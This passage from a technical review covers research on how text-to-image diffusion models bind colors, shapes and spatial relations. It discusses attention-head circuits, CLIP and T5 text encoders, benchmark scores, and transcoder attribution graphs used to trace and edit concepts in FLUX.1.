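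| Text encoding | Colors on the right shapes | Correct relation | Correct relation with "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Random, without word order | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 77% | 76% | 78% |

The second row shows the binding problem in isolation. Without word order, the model still drew the right shapes 86% of the time. It scored about half that on matching colors to shapes and about a quarter of that on the relation, close to what two successive guesses with even odds would give.

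To find the responsible attention heads in the random-embedding model, the team grouped image positions by object and words by role (relation, shape, color). They averaged each head's attention between these groups over all denoising steps, which reduced more than 10 million attention maps to one number per head for each pair of groups. For the first object in the sentence, a single head dominated attention to the relation words.

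This relation head was active from the very first step, when the image was still pure noise. It therefore can't be responding to the objects. The team took the position code $e_i$ of each image position and the vector $v_r$ of each relation word, and computed their match from the head's learned matrices:

$$g_r(i) = (W_q e_i)\cdot(W_k v_r).$$

The attention map for "above" is a smooth gradient that is strongest at the top of the picture. The map for "below and to the right" is roughly the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head's output then marks the positions where attention is strongest with a kind of tag.

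A second head, two layers later, connects each object's positions with its shape word, regardless of where the object is or which object comes first in the sentence. It is most active in the middle of denoising. To test whether this object head depends on the tags, the team gave it only position codes and the relation head's output. The tagged positions then attended to "square", but no clear pattern appeared without the tags.

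Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words cut accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads' attention had little effect. Guessing among eight relations would give 12.5%, so the model still used some information about the relation, perhaps through the weaker heads that handle the second object. The matching test on the object head reduced shape accuracy but left most shapes correct. The tag experiment is the most convincing evidence because it shows how one head's output guides the other. The circuit first uses the relation word to set up places for the objects, then uses the shape words to fill them.

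### One word that carries the relation

The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model, so the team blocked attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation words, the filler words or the color words had little effect. Blocking the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, color matching and relations by 50%, and blocking the first lowered accuracy on relations by 15%.

T5 mixes information between words before the image model receives them, so the vector for "circle" at the end of the sentence can contain the whole arrangement. The team approximated this vector as a sum of four parts:

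$$v^*_{\text{shape 2}} \approx v_{\text{shape 2}} + v_{\text{color 2}} + v_{\text{shape 1}} + v_{\text{relation}} .$$

The sum explained 73% of the vector's variance. The relation part's share rose from 12% in T5's output to 21% after the image model first processed the text, while the shape's share fell from 37.5% to 15%. Training had evidently led the image model to amplify the relation. The team then searched for heads that turn this relation part into a spatial gradient and found one or two, so the T5 model does have a relation head, but it takes its input from a different word.

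Editing the vector confirmed this. Subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects from the lower left to the lower right without changing their shapes or colors. The team shows examples but gives no success rate, and the factor of three makes the edit stronger than an ordinary prompt.

The two circuits also fail differently. Adding "the" before the second object left the random-embedding model unaffected but cut the T5 model's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%. The extra word shifts T5's vector for the second shape in a direction that resembles "lower left". In images 128 pixels wide, the first object moved an average of 34 pixels left relative to the second. Color synonyms and inverted sentences also caused large drops in accuracy.

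Wang, Fan and Pan conclude that reading everything from one word makes a model fragile. But their CLIP model also depends mostly on one word, the second shape word, and adding "the" did not make it worse. Such fusion may therefore be risky mainly when an encoder's vectors change a lot with small changes in wording and the training captions don't include those changes. An image model trained on captions with and without "the" would presumably learn to ignore the difference.

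The experiment is also better evidence about relations than about colors. The code printed in the paper always makes the first-named shape red and the second blue. If the training set used the same rule, a model could infer the colors from word order, which would explain why blocking the color words had little effect.

PixArt-Sigma, a larger public model that also uses T5, reached meaningful accuracy on relations for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some came from the nouns. This is a mixture of the two small circuits, but the evidence comes from one prompt.

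### What CLIP's single vector contains

Many researchers blame binding errors on CLIP's text encoder. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP often can't pick the right caption over one that swaps the colors. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied the single vector into which CLIP compresses a whole picture or caption. Using scenes with two objects, they found that the vector does encode which attributes belong to which object, but in an awkward form.

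Each scene's vector was close to the sum of one vector per object. This sum explained about 90% of the variance for captions and 75% to 84% for one set of pictures. A vector for "red cube" is mostly the sum of "red" and "cube", but the remainder also helps identify the object. Subtracting the separate color and shape vectors from the caption vectors reduced a linear probe's accuracy on single concepts from 100% to 6%, while its accuracy on whole objects stayed at 99%. Subtracting the object vectors instead left the probe unable to identify either concepts or objects.

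Some of this comes without training. A probe identified 60% of the objects from a randomly weighted CLIP text encoder and 71% from a randomly weighted image encoder, compared with 100% and 96% from the trained encoders.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP's joint codes follow a rule by training small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its colors and shapes, then testing them on color-shape pairs absent from training. Single concepts could usually be recovered from the predicted vectors, but accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20% for CLIP's picture vectors and was only slightly higher for its caption vectors. CLIP's codes seem to differ from pair to pair in ways that a simple rule doesn't capture. The researchers suggest that this is why the picture and caption vectors don't match for new pairs, although each encodes which color goes with which shape.

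Such encoders can avoid this failure. The team trained its own on artificial scenes in which three concepts with 50 values each gave 125,000 possible objects. Raising the share of objects seen in training from 30% to 40% took recognition of unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. Products of concept vectors, like the third column in the example above, described the successful encoders best.

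These results don't apply directly to image generation, because Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a vector for each word instead of one for the whole caption. Attribute-object pairs that would be hard to tell apart in a single vector can therefore remain distinct.

### How a color gets into a noun

In CLIP's text encoder, each word attends only to itself and to earlier words, so in "a red cube" the vector for "cube" can take in information from "red", but not the reverse. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, found that most of this transfer happens in the encoder's first attention layer. When they hid the attribute word from attention in that layer, the rate at which requested concepts were missing from the image rose by 58.5 percentage points. Hiding it in a middle layer raised the rate by only 1 point.

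In the control, hiding function words such as "a" in the first layer moved the encoded prompt 8.4 times as far but raised the loss rate by only 1.5 points, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect. The image model presumably still received a vector for "red" itself, so it seems to depend heavily on the information about "red" in the vectors for later words.

The team also proposes first-layer attention as a measure of binding strength, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Attention between an attribute and an object separated correct pairs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But an attribute such as "red" usually appears right next to its noun. When the team controlled for distance between words, the AUC fell to about 0.65, so most of the apparent signal came from how close the words were.

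A color inside a noun's vector can also shift the image model's cross-attention to the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) computed cross-attention maps for the word "carrot" on pictures of a carrot and an eggplant. The map covered the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot". A vector that is mostly the sum of a color part and an object part would behave this way, because a purple region matches the "purple" part strongly even if it matches the "carrot" part badly.

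### Lost, or present and unused?

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 add the T5 text encoder to CLIP but still make binding errors. Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORCA* that T5 preserves the sentence's structure, but in a form shaped by language that is misaligned with the layout of a picture, and that the denoising loss never directly rewards aligning the two.

Their remedy adds a second training target. It starts from the part of T5's prompt vector that differs from CLIP's,

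$$\Delta = W z_{\text{T5}} - z_{\text{CLIP}},$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. A small network turns $\Delta$ into a set of 64 directions $K(\Delta)$ in the image model's activation space, and training minimizes

$$\lVert z - K(\Delta)^{\mathsf T} h\rVert^2 .$$

$h$ is the activation at an image position, and $z$ contains the first 64 principal components of DINOv2's features for the clean image. The prompt thus determines which part of the activation must match the visual features. The extra network is used only during training.

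The team tested a model of 458 million parameters on GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures for requested objects, colors and positions. Accuracy on positions rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and accuracy on assigning two colors to two objects rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. REPA, an earlier method that also uses DINOv2 but does not use the prompt, reached 5.0% and 3.0%. The relative gains are large, but the model still failed on more than nine in ten prompts of each type.

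The diagnosis has less support than the method. To show that the difference between T5 and CLIP matters, Hemmat and colleagues replaced it with T5 alone, CLIP alone or a random input. Each substitute worsened FID, but FID doesn't measure binding, and they trained each configuration only once. The small T5 model of Wang, Fan and Pan also learned to use T5's relation information from the denoising loss alone, so that loss can be enough when every training picture depends on the relation.

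T5 retains binding information at least for simple sentences, since editing its vectors moves the objects in the image. CLIP retains some of this information, but irregularly. Results from TIE, a method that repairs the encoded prompt, are consistent with this difference. TIE strengthens weakly encoded words and pulls each attribute's vector toward its own noun. It raised the color score on the benchmark T2I-CompBench from 0.594 to 0.700 with Stable Diffusion XL, which has only CLIP encoders, but from 0.784 to just 0.794 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which also has T5.

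*CCG Diffusion* (2026) found a similar split. Correcting attention tended to help more in Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP encoder, while adding placement instructions to the prompt helped more in SANA, which uses the language model Gemma as its encoder. For colors, the added instructions helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much. Evidently, a better encoder lets the model use more of the prompt.

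Strong models can still improve with better text conditioning. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that a different form of text conditioning raised Qwen-Image's score on prompts with several relations from 80.0 to 87.7, while a matched version in ordinary language reached 82.5.

### Color and style from a reference image

Text tokens can also pick up content that was never in the prompt. FLUX.2 accepts a reference image along with an instruction, and the tokens of the reference, the instruction and the new image all attend to one another. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) studied how content from the reference reaches the new image. Their instructions never specified the property under study. For color, they paired a plain colored image with an instruction such as "draw a chair in this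 color".

The researchers used attention knockout, which blocks one group of tokens from attending to another in every layer. They also copied the text tokens' activations from one edit into another with the same instruction but a different reference. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the pictures.

| Intervention | Color | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text can't attend to the reference: property lost | 86% | 97% | 46% |
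| New picture can't attend to the reference: property lost | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| All text activations copied: property transferred | 92% | 88% | 1% |
| Only padding tokens copied: property transferred | 85% | 82% | 0% |
| Only the instruction's words copied: property transferred | 0.4% | 3% | 0.4% |

Color and style therefore travel mainly from the reference through the text tokens to the picture, while a face mostly goes directly from the reference to the picture. In another test, the team blocked the direct route in the early layers and then cut off the reference completely. Color and style still appeared in the examples if the text tokens had absorbed them before the cut.

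The separation is less clean for identity than for color. Blocking the text route destroyed identity in 46% of cases, although copying text activations almost never transferred it. The text tokens may help the model use information about a face without containing that information themselves.

The last two rows are the most surprising because the content is in the padding tokens, which fill the prompt up to a standard length and don't correspond to any word. A heat map for "chair" or "color" would therefore miss it.

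Ge and colleagues call this link between reference and text "binding", but their color test uses one color and one object, so it doesn't show how FLUX.2 would match two reference colors to two different objects.

### Scores for large models

GenEval has 100 prompts that specify a position and 100 that assign colors to two objects. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains that the color has to be on the correct object, not just somewhere in the picture. The table combines results from *Mage-Flow* (2026), published in July, and *WeLM-Image* (2026), published in November.

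| Model | Position | Two colors on two objects | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 22% | 45% | *Mage-Flow* |
| FLUX.2 dev | 73% | 78% | *Mage-Flow* |
| Nano Banana Pro | 86% | 65% | *Mage-Flow* |
| Nano Banana Pro | 83% | 50% | *WeLM-Image* |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 88% | 71% | *WeLM-Image* |
| GPT-Image-2 | 83% | 74% | *WeLM-Image* |

All of these models score at least 98% on prompts with a single object. Models have improved greatly, especially on positions, since FLUX.1, in which Mazur and colleagues traced colors leaking between objects.

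The remaining errors are hard to count. Nano Banana Pro's two scores for colors differ by 15 points, and GenEval's automatic grader has become unreliable for recent pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the grader had marked as failures and judged 84% of them correct. The best models' true scores are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

A diffusion model can also take the test in reverse, as a classifier. Given a picture and several captions, the Diffusion Classifier adds noise to the picture, runs Stable Diffusion with each caption $c$, and picks the one that gives the smallest error in predicting the noise:

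$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(z_t, c)\rVert^2 .$$

This removes drawing skill from the test. If the network distinguishes "red cube" from "blue cube", its predictions should differ in the right direction.

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, compared it with CLIP and with ViLT, a network that processes picture and text together. Each picture showed two simple solids and came with five captions, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Two of the captions swapped colors or positions. The table gives accuracy on combinations withheld from fine-tuning.

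| Model | Colors, original | Colors, fine-tuned | Left or right, original | Left or right, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Classifier | 39% | 73% | 25% | 38% |
| CLIP | 34% | 23% | 24% | 35% |
| ViLT | 29% | 83% | 27% | 26% |

Without fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion was only modestly better than chance on colors and close to chance on left and right. Fine-tuning helped a lot with colors, but the classifier scored only 52% on the combinations it had trained on, so the 73% may partly reflect an easier set of pictures. When the wrong captions included no deliberate swaps, the fine-tuned classifier reached 87% on withheld relations, which suggests that it mostly recognized the shapes. The fine-tuned model showed the same weakness when it generated images. It put the cylinder on the left both when asked for a cylinder to the left of a cone and when asked for a cylinder to the right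 of one.

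## Tracing a concept through FLUX.1

When FLUX.1 puts a color on the wrong object, a feature dictionary can show that a "red" feature is active there, but not which earlier features activated it. Mazur and colleagues developed DifFRACT to trace these influences and applied it mainly to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates a picture in four steps. They published the method in June 2026. A later revision replaced several results from a handful of pictures with larger tests, whose results people labeled without knowing which edit they were looking at.

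### From autoencoder to transcoder

In each double-stream block of FLUX.1, joint attention moves information between positions and between the text and image streams, and then each stream's fully connected layer processes each position separately. It is hard to trace a concept through a fully connected layer. Sparse autoencoders before and after the layer would show which features are active at each point, but the earlier features influence the later ones through thousands of neurons that each respond nonlinearly.

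Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this in language models by training a sparse substitute for the layer itself. A transcoder has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder. But where an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

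Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the real layer's output and the second term penalizes the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output. Its direct contribution to a later feature $j$ at the same position is

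$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

If $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $e_j$ is (1, 0.5), the dot product is 1, so an activation of 3 contributes 3. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. An experiment on a single text is less general. It might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

Transcoder features were also about as easy to name as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

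Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder had 49,152 features. The text transcoders left about 0.1% to 1% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained, and the image transcoders left 4% to 30%. Most of the text examples came from padding tokens, which may have made the text outputs easier to predict. At equal sparsity, transcoders were as accurate as sparse autoencoders or slightly more accurate.

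Small errors can build up over 16 blocks and four steps. When the transcoders replaced all 32 real layers, the model still produced roughly the same composition, but textures and small objects changed. The final compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals.

### Making the influences add up

Attention and normalization are also nonlinear, because attention weights depend on the activations and normalization divides each activation by its own standard deviation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with both in language models by running the model once on a prompt, recording the attention weights and normalization divisors, and holding them fixed. Mazur's team did the same for FLUX.1.

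Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.7 to a token with the value 2, and 0.3 to a token with the value 4. The output is 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6. With the weights fixed, doubling the first value adds 1.4. In the real model, doubling that value could also change the weights, so the two contributions would no longer be separate.

The team also adds each transcoder's recorded error back to its output. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original run up to rounding. Within it, the target feature's score before the ReLU, $h^*$, is a sum:

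$$h^* = b^* + \sum_s A_s, \qquad A_s = z_s\,(g_s\cdot d_s)\ \text{ for a feature } s .$$

The vector $g_s$ measures how much $h^*$ changes when something is added where feature $s$ writes its output, and $b^*$ collects the constants. The sum also includes contributions from the transcoder errors, the encoded prompt and the noisy image. A contribution $A_s$ is called an attribution and can be negative.

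Since $g_s$ depends on the recorded attention weights, the connection between two features holds only for one prompt, one starting noise and one step. It is therefore much less general than the fixed dot product. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement model can match every number in a run without using the same mechanism as the original. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but departs from it farther away.

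### Building and pruning a graph

The graph for one feature takes four stages:

1. Choose a target feature at one position and step. A single backward pass through the replacement model gives the attribution of every earlier source.
2. Take the 50 most influential of these features and run a backward pass for each to find its own sources. Repeat until the budget of 1,000 passes runs out, and lump the features not yet examined together as "truncation errors".
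3. Add up each feature's attributions over all positions, so that a feature active at hundreds of image positions becomes a single node.
4. In each stream, keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the target, and then the connections that account for 98% of what remains. Keep all error nodes.

Influence includes indirect routes. The team ignores the signs of the attributions and scales those entering each node so that they sum to 1. If the matrix $S$ holds these shares, the total influence over routes of every length is

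$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I-S)^{-1} - I .$$

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the target's input, then the first feature's influence on the target through the second is 0.2.

For targets in the image stream, the median number of nodes fell from 10,356 to 900 after the third stage and to 310 after the fourth, with about 16,000 connections left. This was still far too much to read, so the researchers grouped similar features by meaning, formed a hypothesis about the mechanism, and tested it by changing those features in the original model.

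For a more systematic check, they took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured how much the others changed. The median rank correlation between predicted influence and actual change was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which connections matter, but features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in actual effect.

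### What the graphs leave out

For image targets, such as why a region is red, named features account on average for 46% of the score that the graph is meant to explain. Errors account for 30% and the raw inputs for 12%, while thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text targets, features account for 84% and errors for 3.5%.

The graphs also omit the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks that follow, though these blocks run normally during interventions.

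Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what information moved from a word to an image position, but not why the position attended to that word. This matters particularly for binding, because in the small models that Wang, Fan and Pan studied, attention heads determined where objects went.

Mazur and colleagues found the case studies through an exploratory search. They ranked features by how sharply and often each was active, and inspected roughly 2,000 of the 1.6 million in the 32 dictionaries. The cases show that readable graphs exist, but not how common they are. The team has released the transcoders, so other researchers can test features that the team didn't choose.

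### The prompt's influence fades

The team traced 20 image-stream features at each of the four steps of FLUX.1 schnell to see how the graphs change during denoising. It later repeated this with new transcoders in FLUX.1 dev (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (40 steps). In those models, it used the steps whose noise levels matched schnell's. The table shows the share of attribution that came from the text stream.

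| Noise level (1 = pure noise) | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In FLUX.1 schnell, connections between the streams also fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all connections. Some shift toward the image is unavoidable, because at the first step the image is pure noise and the prompt is the only source of content. By the last step, the noisy image already shows most of what the model needs.

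An intervention gives better evidence that the text stops mattering by the last denoising steps. The team suppressed the text-stream features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. This removed the cat in 72.2% of generations when done at the first two steps, and in none when done at the last two. The result fits the three-stage account of denoising, in which the main content is settled early.

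Suppressing here means multiplying a feature's activation by −30. As with the negative multipliers used on SDXL Turbo, success at early steps doesn't show that the cat depends on these features in an ordinary run. The comparison between early and late steps is sounder because both used the same multiplier.

FLUX.1 dev closely matches schnell after the first noise level, and its lower starting value comes from six features that were barely active at that level. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text keeps its influence much longer. At pure noise, about half of the attribution in this model comes directly from the encoded prompt instead of from text features, compared with about a quarter in the FLUX models. The graphs from the two newer replications are somewhat less accurate, with median correlations in the removal test of 0.64 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

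### A baseball bat without baseball

For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the team separated two groups of text features. The concept features are active on the words "baseball bat". The context features are inactive on those words but influential in the concept feature's graph. Their strongest examples include "batter", "hand" and "glove".

The team suppressed each group on 16 prompts with three seeds each. Three annotators who did not know which features had been changed used a fixed list of labels to compare the edited pictures with the originals.

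| Suppressed features | Shape kept, but no longer a baseball bat | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the context features typically turned the bat into a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the concept features often turned it into something related, such as a ball. Suppressing both left a recognizable bat in only 2.1% of pictures.

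The size of the context effect depends on how one distinguishes a bat from a stick. When a vision-language model labeled the same pictures, it classified many of the sticks as clear bats, and the 87.5% figure fell to 37.5%. Context features still produced more sticks than concept features did.

Amplifying the same context features can also change which meaning of an ambiguous prompt FLUX.1 draws. For "a bat", the graph included features for both the animal and baseball, but FLUX.1 drew the animal in all five of the team's first examples, so the pictures alone would not have revealed that the baseball meaning was active. In a larger test, multiplying the baseball context features by 30 produced a baseball scene in 33% of pictures, and multiplying them by 100 produced one in 70%.

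### Turning a dog into a cat

Some attributions in the graphs are negative. The graph for a cat feature contained a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and lowered the activity of cat features. Mazur's team called it a suppressor, and reasoned that turning a dog into a cat might require changing this feature as well as the dog features.

| Suppressed on dog prompts | Pictures that showed a cat |
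|---|---|
| Dog features | 2.8% |
| Suppressor | 0% |
| Both | 36.1% |

The test used 12 prompts with three seeds each. The single edits used a multiplier of −60 and the joint edit used −20 and −30, so greater strength doesn't explain the joint edit's successes. But the joint edit failed in almost two-thirds of cases. The first version of the paper tested only a few examples, and the joint edit worked on every seed, which made it look more reliable than it was.

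It is also unclear whether the edit only stops the suppressor from inhibiting the cat features or actively pushes them up. Suppose the suppressor contributes −1 to a cat feature. Setting it to zero would remove the −1, but multiplying it by −30 turns the contribution into +30, which effectively adds a "cat" direction to the text. The dog features evidently have to be weakened before this has much effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the suppressor keeps cats out of ordinary dog pictures. Setting it to zero while suppressing the dog features would test that more directly.

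### White stop signs

FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. This error was traced through an image feature in block 10 that is active on red regions of any object. The feature receives input from text features for the word "red", for related colors such as orange and purple, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes.

With the prompt "a white stop sign on the road", the features for "stop sign" raise the red feature's score and those for "white" lower it. If the contributions were +6 and −4, the red feature would stay active and the sign would come out red, even though "white" lowered the score.

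To correct the color, the team suppressed the red feature together with three text features, which it called companions. It compared four ways of choosing them:

- features that are active on the words of the prompt
- features that are more active than with a neutral prompt
- features that tend to be active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation)
- features that the attribution graph identifies as sources of redness

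The methods had a matched budget, meaning that each suppressed the same number of features with the same multiplier, −80. The test used eight prompts with 30 seeds each. According to the single annotator, 36.2% of the unedited pictures had the requested color. Graph selection raised this to 82.1% and co-activation to 76.7%, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Graph selection destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures, compared with 21.7% for co-activation.

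A vision-language model labeled the pictures from FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table uses its labels for all three models and counts only pictures whose object was red before the edit. Each cell gives the share of these pictures whose object had the requested color after the edit, then the share in which the edit destroyed the object.

| Companions chosen by | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
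|---|---|---|---|
| None (red feature only) | 21.6% / 0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0% |
| Activity on the prompt | 52.3% / 0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Contrast with neutral wording | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Co-activation | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| Attribution graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

Suppressing the red feature alone rarely works, so the associated text features matter too. Finding them doesn't always require a graph. In schnell, looking for features that are active together worked nearly as well as using a graph, and according to the vision-language model's labels, even the difference in destroyed objects was not significant. The case for graphs is stronger in the other two models, though only five of the eight prompts contributed pictures for one and six for the other.

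The correction destroys some objects, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium even graph selection destroyed a third of them. One possible reason is that color can be part of an object's identity. One of the prompts asked for a blue pomegranate, and if the features that make the fruit red also help to make it a pomegranate, no multiplier will change its color without changing anything else. A feature's name doesn't indicate whether an object depends on it.

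### Positions and leaking colors

The graphs contain some evidence about binding. For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of a red image feature included text features for "left". When the prompt swapped the two objects, the graph included text features for "right" instead. These location features were active across the whole phrase about the red object, so the text stream had connected the color with the correct position.

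Editing these features moved objects. Amplifying "right" and suppressing "left", both with a multiplier of 10, put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of generations. Suppressing "left" alone at the same strength put it there in 39%. The opposite edit did not change the composition in 97.5% of generations, as expected for an object already on the left. This control makes the result more convincing than most of the others, but the usable range is narrow, since the paired edit degraded most pictures beyond recognition at a multiplier of 30.

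The team found no clear features for position in the image stream, but they may exist, since the search covered only part of each dictionary and the graphs don't explain attention.

The cause of color leakage is less clear. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the blue image feature contained a few red text features, with attributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. If these weak features cause leakage, amplifying them should turn the cup red. In tests on 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, multiplying the red text features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25% of generations and the surroundings red in 62.5%.

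Mazur and colleagues think the causal direction is clear and attribute the mixed outcome to differences between seeds. But strongly amplified red features might redden something in any picture, whether or not they normally cause leakage. A better test would be to suppress these features in pictures where the color had leaked and see whether the blue returned.

### Reflections

A graph can also help to choose between two features with the same apparent meaning. Blocks 11 and 12 each have an image feature active on reflections in water and mirrors. In the graph of the block 12 feature, the block 11 feature was by far the largest source, which suggested that it was closer to the origin of the concept.

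Suppressing the earlier feature removed the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the reflecting surface intact in 86% of those. Suppressing the later feature left the surface intact in only 37.5% of the pictures where the reflection was removed. The features' top examples alone would have given little reason to prefer one feature over the other.

### Five apples and a room without a cat

Counting errors seem to start in the text stream, where "three apples" mainly activated features for three, but "five apples" activated a mixture of features for two through eight. An image feature in block 14 was about five times as active for "five apples" as for "one apple", but about equally active for three and five, so it appears to represent "several" rather than an exact number.

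The team asked for five objects in 16 prompts and multiplied the features for one number by 30.

| Amplified number | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numbers always gave more objects, but never the exact number named. The team concludes that FLUX.1 represents the order of numbers well and their exact values poorly. The table shows the order clearly, but the evidence on exact values is less conclusive, because a multiplier of 30 takes the features far outside their normal range, and "five" might work better at its ordinary strength.

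Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 usually draws a cat. A text feature for emptiness is active on "without", but amplifying it and related features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

The team's explanation is that the text stream represents the negation correctly but the information never reaches the image. The evidence does not establish the first part. A feature that responds to "empty", "abandoned" and "without" may represent emptiness in general, not the absence of the cat in particular. In that case, the text stream would already have failed to bind "without" to "cat".

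Edits in both streams can fail when the model strongly associates an object with a particular look. For the prompt "a bicycle with square wheels", the text feature for roundness was already much weaker than for a prompt with round wheels, and suppressing it further had no effect. Amplifying text features for angular shapes didn't help either. Amplifying the corresponding image features came closest, but the model only drew square outlines around wheels that stayed round.
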